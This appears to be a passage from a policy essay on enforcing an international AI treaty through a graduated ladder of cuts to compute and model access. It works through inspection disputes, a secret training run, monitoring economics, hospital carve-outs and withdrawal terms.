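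This rung is lenient because little depends on it. A cluster that starts work the day after one register is due need not be listed until the next, three months later, so inspectors can't rely on registers to catch anything quickly.

In the second case, inspectors ask to see a building with an unusual power supply, and the state refuses because the building belongs to its air force. During five days of talks, the inspectors offer to let the air force cover equipment unrelated to AI. The state still refuses, so the cloud companies withdraw 5,000 of the 20,000 chips it rents, and the developers move its users to older models. Two weeks later the state accepts the offer, and the inspectors find radar computers.

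The state had complied with the training limit throughout. It lost a quarter of its rented compute for 14 days, worth about 0.5 out of its yearly 100, plus whatever the newer models would have added. That loss is tolerable for a real breach of the inspection duty, and it would also have been tolerable if the state had been suspended by mistake because the inspectors went to the wrong building.

In the third case, the state secretly runs a training job of 10²⁴ operations on 500 smuggled H100 chips. Each chip can do at most 990 trillion operations a second, and developers commonly get about half of that in training, so the run will take about 23,400 chip-days, or 47 days on 500 chips. Satellites might well miss the site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

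An engineer reports the run on day 40. Two reviewers examine the evidence for two days and conclude that the report is probably true. The director-general orders the emergency cut on day 42, and inspectors demand entry within 24 hours.

The cut prevents the state from copying the half-trained model to its 20,000 rented chips, where training could finish in about three hours, but it cannot stop the run on chips the state holds. If the state opens the site, inspectors can shut the machines down and seal the weights. If it refuses, the ten-day hearing ends on day 53, six days after the model is complete, so the full cut can only punish the state.

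By the earlier sizing formula, even a total cut lasting four years deters only violations that gain a party up to 170. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from the model will probably value it at more than that. The other parties would then need measures outside the ladder, such as sanctions or the protective actions in MIRI's draft.

### How quickly a cut must come

The same arithmetic gives the response window for runs of other sizes.

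| Chips in the run | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Slowest response that can still arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | Consultations as long as the Cotonou Agreement's |
| 500 | 47 days | Five-day clarification |
| 5,000 | 4.7 days | Inspection within 24 hours |
| 20,000 | 28 hours | An automatic limit that the provider set beforehand |

A forbidden run on more than about 156 chips would finish within the 150 days that Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement allows. A run on more than about 4,700 chips would finish within MIRI's five days. These figures assume that inspectors notice the run on its first day, which is optimistic.

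The deadlines also depend on the treaty's compute ceiling. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁴, the window would be a hundred times longer, and 20,000 chips would need almost four months to reach the ceiling. Drafters should therefore calculate the deadlines from their own ceiling and recalculate them as chips get faster.

A provider of large rented clusters has to ask what a job is for before it connects thousands of chips, because any procedure that starts with a complaint is too slow. MIRI's draft requires advance approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and the same check would catch an attempt at a larger run.

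Some breaches build up over months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two countries, one of them six months ahead. If the follower cheats, it advances by doing its own research, which speeds up as it accumulates compute, and by learning from the leader's existing work, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At the start, learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

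In the model, both countries keep adding compute during the pause, doubling it every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later begins from the same gap but with more compute, so it catches up faster.

| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Time to catch the paused leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months |
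| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

The leader keeps its lead only if the cheating is detected and responded to before the cheater catches up. A fixed standard for detection time therefore goes out of date. Detection after ten months is soon enough if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

Gan then asks when both countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring. Each values mutual restraint at 2.5, unanswered cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If monitors find cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay when

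m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)]/w = 0.383/w.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the agreement is no longer sustainable from then on.

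The agreement ends sooner if the leader responds slowly. It lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to act after a finding, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. If 150 days of consultations were added, the agreement would hold only while the follower needed at least about 11.8 months to catch up, and the follower's catch-up time drops below that within the first month of the pause. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, before the consultations ended.

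The model applies only partly to a provider and a recipient. In the model, the injured country responds by restarting its own AI development, never by withholding a benefit. A provider also controls part of a recipient's computing power and can stop it from growing, so the window need not shrink as fast as Gan's does. Many recipients are also much more than six months behind.

Other assumptions limit what drafters can learn about a ladder from the model. Every finding in it is true, so it can't show how much evidence a cut should require. A country that starts to cheat never stops, so a partial cut can't change a government's mind. Gan chose the values of restraint and cheating for illustration, and the month in which the agreement fails depends heavily on them. The more useful result for drafters is that each month of delay shortens the agreement by several months.

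Gan's two countries resemble the United States and China more than they resemble a provider and a recipient. A ladder of benefit cuts will work better on states that depend on the United States and China than on either of those two countries. The two governments have barely begun to talk about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing announced a dialogue on AI after the May 2026 summit, but that Washington had not issued a parallel statement at that point.

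In the model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Cutting technical help may therefore matter more than the price of that help suggests, since it is one way a recipient learns.

### When to cut before talking

Gan's timing condition can be adapted to decide when a provider should skip consultations. Let W be the time left, once a suspicion arises, before the breach becomes irreversible. Let F be the time that reviewers need to assess the evidence, K the length of the talks and L the time that a cut takes to have an effect. Talks can come first if

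F + K + L < W.

In the secret training case, the review takes two days, the talks five and the cut one, for a total of eight days. The engineer came forward with seven days left in the training run, so the talks had to wait until after the cut. If the report had arrived on day 30, with 17 days left, the talks could have come first, unless the warning would have let the state move the chips. Since outsiders don't know exactly when a run will end, the reviewers should use the earliest plausible end date.

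A short window isn't sufficient reason to skip the talks, because the suspicion may be wrong. Let x be the chance that it is right, H the harm that an immediate cut prevents and a later one would not, and E the harm that the cut does to a compliant state. Cutting first is better on average if x·H > (1 − x)·E, which means

x > E/(E + H).

Suppose the large rented clusters account for half the value of the state's rented compute, and losing them for 14 days does the state a harm of about 1. If the immediate cut prevents a harm of 50, a 2 percent suspicion is enough to justify it. But if the cut also shuts down hospital systems and does a harm of 200, it takes an 80 percent suspicion. Carve-outs for such systems therefore allow the emergency rung to be fast.

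A threshold of 2 percent would also let a nervous director-general cut access every month, which would destroy trust that the formula doesn't count. The ladder therefore requires better-than-even odds. If an immediate cut would prevent nothing, H is zero and the provider should talk first, however short the window is.

### Judging when to restore benefits

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, proposes four criteria for deciding when a treaty should relax its limits on AI, in descending order of importance: accuracy, the preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. They concern limits that bind every member and should loosen as the technology becomes safer. A restoration test concerns one state that broke a rule, but the criteria still help to compare possible tests. The grades below are the author's own.

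| Restoration test | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Six months without a new violation | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Completed inspection and repair | High | Medium | High | High |
| Experts judge that the state is trustworthy | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

An accurate test measures whether the breach is over, even when someone is trying to manipulate the result. A fixed date doesn't measure this, since the suspended state only has to wait. A period without new violations is better, but a state that hides its violations well will also have a clean record. False alarms are possible too. Finke warns that if a limit depends on the absence of AI incidents, someone who wants to keep the limit could cause one. A rival could likewise plant evidence against a suspended state.

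Completed inspections are a good condition for restoring benefits because they check the problem that led to the suspension, as Kyoto's reviewers did when they visited Greece. Inspections limit a state's sovereignty somewhat, but the state accepted them when it joined. Requiring a general judgment that the state is trustworthy would go beyond the treaty's terms. Finke makes a similar point about expert councils, whose views of AI risk may differ from those of the governments they bind.

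Verifiability should count for more in choosing conditions for restoring benefits than Finke says it should in choosing conditions for relaxing limits. The provider and the recipient are already in a dispute, and each has a reason to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor. The condition in the ladder that is hardest to verify is "weights sealed", because a state can keep a hidden copy. Half the benefits therefore return only after six months, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers time to find a hidden copy.

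Finke recommends that, during the agreement's first five years, a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. A suspended state can't wait that long to learn what it must do, so the ladder states the tests in advance. Each suspension order should name the sites and chips the tests apply to.

### Harm to civilians, hospitals and cyber defence

One objection to cutting AI access is that it hurts people who had no part in the breach. The ladder limits this harm by starting with the largest clusters, which spares schools and small companies. Ordinary users also keep access to an older model until rung 4.

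Safety is another reason for this. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people move to channels that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent said their organisations had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those were company bans, but users would probably respond similarly to a national one. They would download open models, and the provider could no longer spot misuse.

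Hospitals may come to depend on foreign models for reading scans or planning treatment, and an interruption of a few days could then kill people. MIRI's texts protect such users only loosely. The earlier one lets the council exempt medical technology from the training limits by a two-thirds vote, and both versions require states that take protective actions to minimise harm to essential services "wherever practical". Hospitals need a firmer promise, so under the ladder each state registers its critical users when it joins, and the provider tests once a year that it can keep serving them while cutting off everyone else. In June 2026, two models were suddenly withdrawn because their provider couldn't separate its users.

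A government could try to hide forbidden work behind a hospital's account. If registered users can connect all 2,000 of their rented chips, they could complete a forbidden run in about 12 days. If each user may connect at most 64 chips, the same run would take one user about a year. The provider should also watch for registered accounts that suddenly exchange large amounts of data, which could mean they are training a model together.

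Cyber defence is harder to exempt. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in someone else's software. The people who defend a country's networks may also work alongside those who attack foreign ones. The ladder therefore exempts named hospitals, utilities and emergency services, but not armies or intelligence agencies, and the provider can refuse requests to write working attacks. This leaves some legitimate defenders worse off during a suspension, although everyone continues to receive fixes for known flaws.

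Joint safety research should continue as well, because suspending it would punish the provider along with the recipient. In Gan's model, if both countries do the same verified safety research during the pause, the agreement holds until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

### Fear of revocation

A state may refuse to join if it could later lose the benefits. Suppose it would build its own AI services outside the treaty, worth 40 a year. If it joins, it receives 100 a year but neglects its own services until they are worth 10. During a full suspension it is worse off than if it had never joined. It still gains on average from joining unless it expects to spend more than two-thirds of its time fully suspended.

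Governments probably worry more about the timing of a suspension than about the average harm it would do. A suspension during an epidemic or a cyberattack could do far more harm than the same suspension in a quiet year, and a hostile provider might deliberately wait for such a crisis. A government with this worry would value guaranteed access for critical users more than a small reduction in the size of the cuts. It would also place more value on a rule that makes the ladder the only lawful way to withdraw a benefit and provides extra chip-hours as compensation for any cut that turns out to be wrong.

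The right to leave also matters because, Finke argues, a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, but the fastest-built frontier data centre took only about that long to construct. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

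MIRI's terms make sense for a treaty whose members fear that one country could endanger everyone. But a recipient that joins under them risks losing even the chips it bought before it signed. A treaty could instead let a small state that leaves keep those chips under monitoring and return only what it received through the treaty. The same promise to a state with 100,000 chips would be much more dangerous.

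The ladder should continue to apply until the withdrawal notice period ends, however long the drafters make that period. Suspending benefits cannot influence a state that has already left, and North Korea left the IAEA three days after losing the agency's assistance.
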